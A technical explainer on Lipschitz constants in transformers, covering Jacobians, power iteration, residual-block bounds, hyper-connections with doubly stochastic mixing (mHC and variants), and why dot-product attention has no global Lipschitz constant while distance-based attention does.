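# Lipschitz constants of transformer blocks and bounded Lipschitz maps as a criterion for stable deep networks

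## Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and the parts of a transformer

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input from any starting point in any direction moves the output at most three times as far.

Deep learning took up the idea because neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes. If a classifier has a small Lipschitz constant, an attacker who alters an image slightly can shift its scores only slightly. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. Training a large transformer sometimes fails. The loss spikes, or the run diverges, meaning that its loss or its activations (the values computed inside the network) grow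 without recovering or become undefined. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, conjecture that enforcing a limit on the Lipschitz constant could fix loss spikes at large scale. Judging that conjecture requires distinguishing between a proved limit, the sensitivity measured on real inputs, and whether a training run avoids these failures.

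### The definition

Take a function f, a set D of permitted inputs, and a norm (a measure of the size of a vector) for the inputs and for the outputs. The function is K-Lipschitz on D if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for every x and y in D.

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant of f on D. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality, and any number that provably satisfies it is a Lipschitz bound. A map whose constant is below 1 is a contraction, meaning it brings any two points closer together.

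The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the whole real line, because its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 1. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant on the real line, because its slope grows without limit as x increases. If the inputs are at most 2, its Lipschitz constant is e², or about 7.4, and if they are at most 10, it is about 22,000. Limiting the size of the inputs does not give every function a Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of √|x|, whose slope becomes infinite at zero.

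The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is also the largest operator norm of its Jacobian over the input set, provided that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at the point x, and its operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. The Lipschitz constant cannot be larger than this because, as the input moves along the straight line from x to y, the output moves at most ‖J‖ times as fast, so its total movement is at most the largest ‖J‖ on the line times the distance from x to y. The result also holds for Lipschitz functions with corners, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere and the corners can be left out.

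The operator norm of the Jacobian at an input is the local sensitivity there. The Lipschitz constant is the largest local sensitivity, so any measured sensitivity is a lower bound on it, while proofs give upper bounds. A measured sensitivity and a proven bound for the same network can therefore both be correct even when they differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Matrices and power iteration

Multiplication by a matrix W has Jacobian W everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W. In the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. If a vector's size is measured by its largest absolute entry, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of W.

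The matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has row sums 3 and 9, so its Lipschitz constant in the largest-entry norm is 9. Its spectral norm is √45, or about 6.7082. One can calculate the spectral norm of such a small matrix by hand, but the usual method for the matrices in a real network is power iteration. Each round multiplies a vector by A, then by the transpose of A, and rescales the result to length 1. This stretches the component along the top singular direction more than any other, so the vector turns towards that direction.

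| Round | Vector v (length 1) | Length of Av |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 5.0000 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.6717 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.7077 |
| Limit | (0.707, 0.707) | 6.7082 |

The second singular value of A is √5, a third of the first, and each round squares that ratio, so the unwanted component shrinks ninefold relative to the top one. When the two largest singular values are nearly equal, convergence is slow. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a "bound" computed with a few rounds of power iteration is, strictly, slightly too small. A start at (1, −1) would never find the top direction, so implementations start from a random vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, pointed out that automatic differentiation can supply the multiplications, so the method works even for layers whose matrix is too large to write out.

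### Combining the parts

Two rules bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole function using the constants of its parts. Constants multiply when functions are composed, so if f magnifies a change by at most 3 and g by at most 2, applying f and then g magnifies it by at most 6. Constants add when functions are added, because the output of f + g moves by at most the movement of f plus the movement of g. Both rules give upper bounds, and the actual constant may be much lower.

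The remaining part is the activation function, the simple nonlinearity between matrices. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) list a Lipschitz constant of 1 for ReLU and tanh, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, they prove a constant of ½, where earlier papers had given 1. Because ReLU's constant is 1, the Lipschitz constant of a network that alternates matrices with ReLUs is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms.

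The product of spectral norms can be an exact or a very loose bound on the Lipschitz constant of a composition of linear maps. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1/3, which has spectral norm 3. Applying A twice gives the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1/9, whose spectral norm is 9, so the product bound 3 × 3 = 9 is exact. Let B be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/3 and 3. B also has spectral norm 3, so the product bound for BA is again 9. But B shrinks the direction that A stretches, and BA is the identity, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For ten such pairs in sequence, the bound is about 3.5 billion and the constant is still 1. The product is exact only when each matrix maps a direction it stretches most onto a direction that the next matrix stretches most.

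In trained networks these directions mostly don't line up. Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks on a synthetic task with only two input numbers, so a fine grid search could come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1. Their tighter method, which accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring matrices, lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still more than a hundred times the grid search value. These networks had only 20 neurons per layer, and the ratio may be different for a transformer. But the bound can quickly grow far above the true constant as layers are added, so a huge product of norms is weak evidence that a network is sensitive.

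The exact constant is also hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing it in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard (no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = NP), even for a ReLU network with two layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the result to every p-norm. With three or more layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and the obvious algorithm checks them all. The number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of n neurons and d inputs, and Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method does essentially better in the worst case. This is feasible with two inputs, but not with the hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe each word in a language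 model.

### What a transformer consists of

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of d numbers. A sequence of n tokens is then a table with n rows and d columns. The transformer passes this table through a stack of layers, each with the same two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, gives a score, or logit. A softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the values. Real models run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, join their outputs and multiply the result by one more matrix.

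The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, usually mapping it to a wider space, applies an activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d.

A residual connection adds the output of each of these parts to its input, and the resulting map x + f(x) is called a residual block. The identity map has a constant of 1, so by the addition rule the block has a constant of at most 1 plus that of f. A transformer layer is two residual blocks in sequence, one with attention and one with a feed-forward network. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard size, with learned adjustments. Pre-LN designs apply it only to the input of f, and post-LN designs apply it after the addition. The final prediction layer (also called the head or unembedding) is a matrix that turns the last vector into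 one score per possible next token, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

The composition and addition rules handle most of this list. Matrices have spectral norms, activation functions have known constants, and residual connections are sums. Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. A product of two Lipschitz functions need not be Lipschitz. For example, x is Lipschitz over the real numbers, but x² is not. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs, though it has one on any bounded set.

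### Which norm?

The Lipschitz constant of a transformer depends on how we measure the size of a change to the whole n × d table of tokens. The Frobenius norm treats the table as one long vector and takes the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The max-token norm computes the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, and takes the largest.

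The Frobenius and max-token norms give the same Lipschitz constant for any operation that handles tokens separately and preserves the width of their vectors. For attention, the constants can differ. Suppose a head with fixed attention weights copies the first token's value to every position. If that value moves by a distance δ, each of the n outputs also moves by δ. The largest movement of any token is unchanged, so the copying step has a constant of 1 in the max-token norm. In the Frobenius norm, the total movement grows from δ to √n·δ, so the constant is √n, or 32 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

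Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves more generally that averaging with weights that sum to 1 never increases the max-token norm, and that converting a bound from one norm to the other can increase it by a factor of up to √n. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, find that on bounded inputs the Lipschitz constant of attention grows like √n, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. Emadi derives a bound for bounded inputs that does not depend on sequence length. These results look contradictory but are compatible, because Castin and colleagues measure change summed over the sequence, while Emadi measures the largest change in any single token.

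There is a good case for the max-token norm, since attention averages over tokens and layer normalisation acts on each token separately. But a bound in this norm does not limit how many tokens move at once, which may matter for a training loss that sums over all positions. Emadi makes the same reservation.

Measuring vectors by root-mean-square size also changes the Lipschitz constant of a matrix from d_in to d_out dimensions, which becomes its spectral norm times √(d_in/d_out). The correction factors for widening and narrowing cancel in a feed-forward network, but the factor remains in the final prediction layer, which maps from the model's width to the size of the vocabulary. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, favour this measure because it predicts well how much a training step will change a layer's output. Gradient updates line up with the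 layer's own inputs, so the actual change is close to the worst case the norm allows. They also want a norm in which the best learning rate stays the same as a network grows wider or deeper, so that engineers don't have to retune it at every size.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Emadi warns that the transformer literature uses "stability" in several non-equivalent senses. Three of these senses matter for the claim that bounded Lipschitz maps make training stable.

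A layer can be called stable if it has a modest Lipschitz constant on the inputs it receives, and a network can be called stable if the map from its first layer to its output has a modest constant. Stable layers do not guarantee a stable network, because their constants may multiply through the depth. Both definitions treat the weights as fixed. A training run, which changes the weights thousands of times, is stable if it does not diverge. Whether it diverges also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the data.

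The Lipschitz constant of a network with fixed weights is also relevant to training. When a training step changes the weights of one layer, that layer's output shifts, and the layers above can magnify the shift by as much as their Lipschitz constant. If that constant is small, a small shift cannot cause a large change in the network's output. This is the best theoretical reason to expect bounded maps to train more safely.

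A small Lipschitz constant is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable training, as a model with a single weight shows. The model f(x) = wx has Lipschitz constant |w|. Suppose gradient descent trains it on one example, with input 1 and target 0, using the squared error ½w². A learning rate of 3 is too large, because each step replaces w by −2w. If w starts at 0.01, the Lipschitz constant exceeds 10,000 after twenty steps. If the target is 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.5, the error halves at every step and training converges to w = 1,000, despite the large Lipschitz constant.

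Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and other standard safeguards from a transformer with 145 million parameters, and the training run diverged. When they also capped the norm of the weight matrices after every training step, the same design trained stably. The capped models that came close to normal accuracy had astronomically large proven bounds for the whole network, so a small proven bound cannot be what kept training stable, even though the result appears to support the conjecture. The largest activations in the capped models were also far smaller than in an ordinary transformer, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps why they trained stably.

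## Residual connections and growth with depth

By the addition rule, a residual block x + f(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L if its branch f has constant L. For any two inputs x and y,

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖x − y‖.

The 1 comes from the skip path, which carries x past the branch unchanged, and the L comes from the branch.

For N blocks in sequence, with branch constants L₁ to L_N, the constants multiply:

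(1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) ⋯ (1 + L_N) ≤ exp(L₁ + L₂ + ⋯ + L_N).

The inequality holds because 1 + t ≤ eᵗ for every number t. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) use the same inequality for the Jacobian at a single input, with each branch's local sensitivity in place of its Lipschitz constant. They caution that such an upper bound cannot prove that the curvature of the training loss rises with depth.

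The exponential form is useful because it depends only on the sum of the branch constants. A branch constant of 0.1 in each of 10 blocks, or 0.001 in each of 1,000 blocks, keeps the bound below e, or about 2.7.

### How tight the bound is

The bound 1 + L is exact if f(x) = x, because the branch has constant 1 and the block doubles its input. If f(x) = −x, the branch also has constant 1 and the bound is still 2, but the block outputs zero for every input, so its actual constant is 0. A branch that rotates two-dimensional vectors by a quarter turn has constant 1 too. Its output is perpendicular to its input, so their sum is √2 times as long as the input, and the block's constant is √2.

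A transformer with 24 layers has 48 residual blocks. If every branch has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound for the stack is 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. The stack reaches this bound if every branch returns its input unchanged. If every branch instead rotates its input by 90 degrees, the stack multiplies the distance between any two inputs by (√2)⁴⁸ = 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If every branch computes f(x) = −x, the first block maps all inputs to zero. All three networks have the same branch constants, so we cannot use those constants to determine which one a given network resembles.

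Real branches are nonlinear and point in different directions at different inputs, so we should expect the bound to be loose, as Scaman and Virmaux found for ordinary ReLU networks. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024), a study of residual networks for image reconstruction, also warns that multiplying layers' Lipschitz constants can give a loose bound.

### Scaling and averaging the branches

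Dividing each residual branch by the number of blocks keeps the network's Lipschitz bound from growing without limit as depth increases. With 48 blocks of the form x + f(x)/48, where each f has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound is (1 + 1/48)⁴⁸, or about 2.7. As the number of blocks increases, the bound approaches e but never exceeds it.

Another way is to take a weighted average of the input and the branch:

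(1 − 1/48) x + (1/48) f(x).

If f has constant 1, the bound for each block is 47/48 + 1/48 = 1, so the bound for the whole stack is 1 at any depth. Large and colleagues introduced this form with the modular norm, a way of measuring changes to a network's weights that takes its architecture into account. They recommend that every block have a sensitivity of 1, where a module's sensitivity is an estimate of its Lipschitz constant. A block sensitivity of 1 plus a term proportional to 1/N would also keep the whole network's sensitivity bounded as the depth N grows, but they prefer exactly 1 because it simplifies the formula for the modular norm. They also prove that, with averaged blocks, the bounds on the network's second derivatives do not depend on its depth.

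Averaging, (47/48)x + f(x)/48, replaces part of the input with the branch output at every block. After 48 blocks, the original vector's direct contribution has a weight of (47/48)⁴⁸, or about 0.36, and the branch outputs make up the rest. In the scaled form x + f(x)/48, that weight stays at 1.

Neither form helps much if the branch constants are large. If each branch has constant 8, an averaged block in a 48-block network has a bound of 47/48 + 8/48 = 55/48, and the whole network has a bound of (55/48)^48 ≈ 690. For branches with constant L, the averaged network's bound approaches e^(L−1) as depth grows, so it stays bounded with depth but is still exponential in L.

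Dividing by 48 also does not impose a limit if the weights can grow freely. Training can multiply the last matrix of every branch by 48, which cancels the division and restores x + f(x). The averaged form therefore needs a separate limit on the weights. Large and colleagues chose initial weights that satisfy such a limit but did not enforce it during training, which they list as a limitation.

Some of their unit sensitivities are also estimates rather than proven bounds. For example, they assign √2 × GELU a sensitivity of 1, assuming that the inputs have a balanced mix of positive and negative entries, but its Lipschitz constant over all inputs is about 1.6. If that were the only discrepancy, and it affected the 24 feed-forward blocks out of 48, the bound for the stack would rise from 1 to only about 1.35. The increase is small because averaging gives the error in each branch constant a weight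 of 1/48.

### Lower bounds and invertibility

The block with f(x) = −x satisfies any upper bound and is useless, because every input gives the same output. To carry information through a deep network, a block must also not shrink differences too much. If L is below 1, the triangle inequality gives a lower limit as well:

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L) ‖x − y‖.

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) proved that if f has a Lipschitz constant L < 1, the residual block z = x + f(x) is invertible and its inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). To recover x from z, the method starts with z as its guess for x and repeatedly replaces the guess with z − f(x), evaluated at the current guess. Because f is a contraction, each step multiplies the error by at most L. For example, if f(x) = x/2 and z = 3, the guesses are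 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 and so on, converging to x = 2.

A residual block x + f(x) is invertible if the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1, but this condition is not necessary. For example, f(x) = 5x has constant 5, and the block x + f(x) = 6x is still easy to invert. Kim and colleagues point out that a sequence of invertible blocks is also invertible, so the guarantee extends to any depth.

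To meet the condition, Behrmann and colleagues rescaled every matrix in a branch so that its spectral norm, as estimated by power iteration, was below 1. Power iteration underestimates the norm, so they also checked the exact values after training. Their classifiers performed about as well as ordinary residual networks on three standard datasets of small images. The method does not carry over directly to transformers. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so no fixed rescaling makes it a contraction.

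Invertibility alone is also a weak guarantee. If f(x) = −0.99x, each block is invertible but keeps only 1% of the difference between any two inputs. After 48 blocks, the difference has shrunk by a factor of 10⁹⁶, which makes it too small to represent in the 16-bit and 32-bit number formats common in training. Lower and upper limits both multiply through the depth, and the next table gives them for a stack of 48 blocks. A lower limit of 0 means that the stack may erase a difference entirely.

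| Block | Branch constant | Upper limit on stretching | Lower limit on stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + f(x) | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| x + f(x)/48 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| (47/48)x + f(x)/48 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| x + f(x) | 8 | 6.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 0 |
| x + f(x)/48 | 8 | 1,600 | 0.00016 |
| (47/48)x + f(x)/48 | 8 | 690 | 0.00005 |

With branch constants of 1, scaled branches are the best compromise in the table because no difference grows more than 2.7-fold or shrinks to less than about a third. The averaged form limits growth more tightly but allows more shrinking.

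Shrinking also affects training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each block's Jacobian, which has the same singular values as the Jacobian itself, so the limits in the table apply to gradients too. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, a gradient can shrink but not grow on its way back to the early layers. Luo and colleagues call this shrinkage gradient norm attenuation and note that it limits what such a network can express.

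### Hyper-connections

In an ordinary residual network the skip path has a constant of exactly 1, so all the growth comes from the branches. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, at ByteDance, proposed a more flexible skip path. Their network keeps n parallel copies, or streams, of each token's vector, usually four. If the rows of X are the streams, a block computes

X_new = H X + w f(r X).

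The row r and the column w each contain n weights. The weights in r combine the streams into one input for the branch, and those in w add the branch's output back to the streams. The n × n matrix H mixes the streams with each other. The network learns all three, and in the stronger version it also adjusts them for each token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the formula reduces to x + f(x).

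Zhu and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Using four streams raised the average benchmark score from 62.5 to 63.8, while a single stream with learned weights scored 62.3. They saw no loss spikes in any run where the weights adapted to the token.

The mixing matrix H can make the skip path grow even if every branch outputs zero. In that case, 48 blocks multiply the streams by the product of 48 mixing matrices. If each matrix stretches the same direction by a factor of 1.2, the product stretches it by about 6,300.

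In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) reported growth of this size in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss surged at around step 12,000, and the gradient norm became unstable at the same time. They multiplied the model's mixing matrices together and measured the gain of the product, meaning its largest absolute row sum for the forward pass and its largest absolute column sum for the backward pass. The gain peaked at about 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary skip path.

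This is better evidence than a product of separate norms because Xie and colleagues multiplied the matrices before taking the norm, so the result already accounts for directions that don't line up from one matrix to the next. However, they averaged over the tokens of one selected sequence, and the gain describes only the skip path.

### Making the mixing matrix doubly stochastic

Xie and colleagues fixed the problem with manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which make H doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering does not change the overall length of X, and averaging vectors of equal length cannot produce a longer one, so the spectral norm of H is at most 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also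 doubly stochastic, so this bound holds for the skip path at any depth.

In practice, the network first computes an unconstrained matrix and exponentiates each entry to make it positive. It then rescales the columns and rows in turn so that they sum to 1. This procedure, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, reaches an exactly doubly stochastic matrix only after infinitely many rounds. Xie and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds, and the maximum gain of the skip path was then about 1.6.

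| 27-billion-parameter model | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gain of the skip path | 1 | about 3,000 | about 1.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

The constrained model had a smooth gradient norm and a final training loss 0.021 below that of the ordinary residual model. mHC added 6.7% to training time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the same constraint as part of the V4 models' architecture.

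These results support the view that growth along the skip path harms training, but two details weaken this inference. The unconstrained model had a gain of 3,000 and a loss surge, yet it recovered and beat the ordinary residual model on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues ran. They also made the weights r and w non-negative when they constrained the mixing matrix H, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from limiting the spectral norm of H.

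### The branches remain unbounded

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections bound the skip path and not the branches. If the weights are held fixed, a block's Lipschitz constant is at most

‖H‖ + ‖w‖ ‖r‖ L ≤ 1 + ‖w‖ ‖r‖ L.

In mHC, each entry of r lies between 0 and 1 and each entry of w between 0 and 2. With four streams, the length of r is therefore below 2 and that of w is below 4, so the bound for the block is 1 + 8L. If the branch has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound is 9, compared with 2 for an ordinary residual block. Over 48 blocks, the proven bound is about 6.4 × 10⁴⁵, which is larger than the bound for the ordinary network, even though mHC outperformed that network.

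Holding the weights fixed is also an idealisation, because the network computes H from X itself. If X changes by a small amount D, the mixed streams change by

H(X + D) D + (H(X + D) − H(X)) X.

The doubly stochastic constraint limits the first term to the size of D. It does not limit the second term, which depends on how quickly H changes with its input and on how large X is. So even the skip path is guaranteed to be non-expansive only when the mixing weights are held fixed.

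### Variants from 2026

Several groups have tried to enforce the constraint more exactly. Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, warn that 20 rounds of rescaling may be too few for difficult matrices, which leaves the operator norm uncontrolled. For four streams, they reduce the problem to three unknowns and solve it with Newton's method, which is more accurate and, on large batches, more than 20 times faster. *go-mHC* (2026) avoids iteration by constructing the matrix directly from a generalisation of orthostochastic matrices. An orthostochastic matrix consists of the squared entries of an orthogonal matrix, so its rows and columns sum to 1.

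Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, measured the error in a trained 28-layer mHC model. Some column sums reached 2.0 in individual mixing matrices and 3.6 in the product of all 28, and the spectral norm of the product grew with depth. The error is still modest, because the spectral norm of a non-negative matrix is at most √(largest row sum × largest column sum). The algorithm rescales the rows last, so the row sums are 1, and a largest column sum of 3.6 limits the norm of the product to about 1.9.

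Liu and colleagues also found that the learned matrices had barely moved from the identity, where they started. In mHC and two variants with exactly doubly stochastic matrices, the largest entry in a typical row was between 0.9 and 1. They argue that the constraint itself discourages mixing. For example, with two streams, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) preserves the average of the streams but multiplies their difference by 0.8. After 48 such blocks, about 0.002% of the difference remains unless the branches renew it, and a network can avoid this loss by keeping the streams unmixed.

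This finding suggests another explanation for mHC's stability: its skip path may be almost an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues' own method helps to separate the two explanations. It allows negative entries in H but keeps the row and column sums and the spectral norm at 1. The learned matrices moved well away from the identity, yet the gradient norm stayed as low and steady as in mHC, while unconstrained hyper-connections produced large spikes. This is good evidence that limiting the norm is enough to stabilise the skip path in models with 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters. Average benchmark accuracy was 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with mHC.

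The newest variant, *cmHC* (2026), forces some mixing by pulling H towards the matrix that averages all streams equally. It does this only in the first few blocks, because too much mixing makes the streams indistinguishable. The paper's bound on the difference between streams is a product over blocks, in which each term is a mixing factor plus the Lipschitz constant of a linearised branch, so the branches contribute to growth in this bound as well.

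*cmHC* also shows how the harm from an unconstrained H changes with scale. The table gives the validation loss on web text (lower is better) for two model sizes, averaged over three runs.

| Skip path | 12 blocks | 48 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary stream | 3.564 | 3.244 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 3.474 | 3.191 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | 3.480 | 3.236 |
| Four streams, mHC | 3.478 | 3.192 |
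| Four streams, *cmHC* (first two blocks) | 3.469 | 3.190 |

With 12 blocks, unconstrained mixing kept almost all of the advantage of four streams over one. With 48 blocks, it lost most of that advantage, as we would expect if the mixing matrices compound. The larger model also has eight times as many parameters, so depth may not be the only cause. At both sizes, four streams with no mixing matched mHC to within run-to-run variation. In these small models, the benefit came from having several streams, and the constraint mainly prevented the mixing from doing damage.

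The *cmHC* experiments also compare mHC and *cmHC* over the first 2,000 training steps of a model with 300 billion parameters. The gradient norm fluctuated more with mHC, although both methods aim for a mixing matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1.

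## The Lipschitz constant of attention

The bounds on residual blocks took the branch constant L as given. For an attention branch, L is finite only if the inputs are bounded.

An attention head's output for token i is the average Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ of the value vectors vⱼ under the softmax weights pᵢⱼ, so the input affects the output through both the values and the weights. The effect through the values is easy to bound because the weights sum to 1, but the effect through the weights is harder to bound.

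### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Suppose each token is a single number and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The score between tokens i and j is then xᵢxⱼ. For the three tokens (0, R, −R), the first token's scores are all zero, so its attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0.

If the first token moves slightly, its own value moves too, which contributes 1/3 to the derivative of its output. Its score with token j also changes, at rate xⱼ, and the softmax then changes the weight on token j at rate pⱼ(xⱼ − m), where m is the weighted average of the tokens. Multiplying by the values and summing gives

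Σ pⱼ(xⱼ − m)xⱼ = Σ pⱼxⱼ² − m²,

which is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Here it equals 2R²/3, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is 2R²/3 + 1/3. That is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as every one of these derivatives, and they have no upper limit, so it does not exist.

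Kim and colleagues proved this for tokens of any width, any number of heads and every p-norm, if the weight matrices are not zero. For wider tokens, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and its entries can be arbitrarily large. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not, in general, make attention Lipschitz. If the query matrix has full rank, some token's query cancels the bias exactly, and the same argument applies to that token.

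The output stays within the range of the tokens because it is an average of them. The sensitivity is unbounded because a tiny change in the input can move the output across that whole range. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. By the time the first token reaches 1, almost all of its weight is on the token at 100, and the derivative has fallen to about 10⁻³⁹.

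The example therefore needs one token with a query near zero and other tokens that are large. The large tokens can be equal, because the variance includes the token at zero. The tokens (0, R, R) give a derivative of 2R²/9 + 1/3, which also grows without limit, but a third as fast. In a language model, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the order (R, −R, 0) gives the third token the same derivative as the first token has in (0, R, −R).

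Inputs like these are unusual. Castin and colleagues proved that when all the tokens of a fixed sequence are multiplied by an increasing factor, the local sensitivity of the head eventually settles at no more than √n times the norm of the value matrix, unless some token has a tie for its highest score. A token at zero has such a tie, because all its scores are equal. Ties have probability zero in random sequences, but the example with R = 100 shows that a near-tie is enough to make the sensitivity large at any finite size.

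Kim and colleagues also checked whether the problem shows up numerically. They took the block x + c·f(x), where f was an attention layer with random weights and c was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They set one of 64 tokens to zero and tried to recover the input by the fixed-point iteration for invertible residual blocks. The iteration failed for dot-product attention but worked for their Lipschitz replacement when c was small enough.

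### Attention by distance

The replacement scores a pair of tokens by how close the query is to the key:

score(i, j) = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d_k,

where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. It also uses the same matrix for queries and keys. In the example, the first token's scores become 0, −R² and −R². The weights on the two distant tokens shrink like e^(−R²), which is faster than their squared distance grows. The derivative is now (1 + 4R²e^(−R²)) / (1 + 2e^(−R²)). It peaks at about 1.65, near R = 1.35, and is almost exactly 1 when R = 10.

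The guarantee fails if the query and key matrices differ. Suppose the query matrix is 2, the key matrix is 1 and the tokens are (R, 3R). The first token's query is 2R and the keys are R and 3R, so both keys are at distance R from the query and each token gets a weight of ½, however large R is. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is ½ − R², or −99.5 when R = 10. If the matrices are the same, a token's key equals its query, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible. Other tokens can then get a substantial share of the weight only if their keys are close to that query or there are many of them.

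Kim and colleagues also multiplied each head's output by the query matrix times its own transpose, divided by √d_k. Differences between tokens in directions that the query matrix maps to zero do not affect the attention weights, so without this step distant tokens could keep large weights and the output could vary widely. The multiplication removes those directions from the output.

The resulting bound still grows with the number of tokens n, because many distant tokens can together hold a large share of the weight. If the other n − 1 tokens are all at distance z from a token, after absorbing the constants into z, the weighted average of their squared distances is

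(n − 1)z²e^(−z²) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−z²)).

Increasing z raises this average only while the n − 1 small weights add up to a large share, which requires e^(z²) to be at most roughly n, so the best z² is about log n. The largest possible average c solves c·e^(c+1) = n − 1. This maximum is 0.46 for 3 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.5 for a million.

If we measure a change to the table of tokens by its largest entry (the maximum norm), the Lipschitz bound is (4c + 1/√d_k) times a product of matrix norms, so it grows like log n. Kim and colleagues searched for sensitive inputs with 100 to 1,000 scalar tokens, and the largest sensitivity they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound. The gap between the two could come from an imperfect search or a loose constant in the bound.

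In the Euclidean norm, the bound grows like √n·log n. The Jacobian has one block of rows for each of the n output tokens. If each block has operator norm at most B, the full Jacobian has norm at most √n·B, because the squared Euclidean norm sums the squared changes in all n outputs.

Distance-based attention takes about as long to compute as dot-product attention: one epoch of training a five-layer model took 108 seconds with the distance-based version and 110 seconds with the dot-product version. Distance-based attention also lost little accuracy in Kim and colleagues' small language models, and it trained at depths where dot-product attention failed. Standard transformers instead use dot-product attention and limit the size of its inputs through layer normalisation.

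### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Suppose no token's vector is longer than R. Castin and colleagues proved that a single head then has a Lipschitz constant, in the Frobenius norm, of at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d_k. For large R, this is about 3.5·‖V‖‖A‖R²√n. It grows with the square of the token size, as in the example with (0, R, −R), and with the square root of the sequence length.

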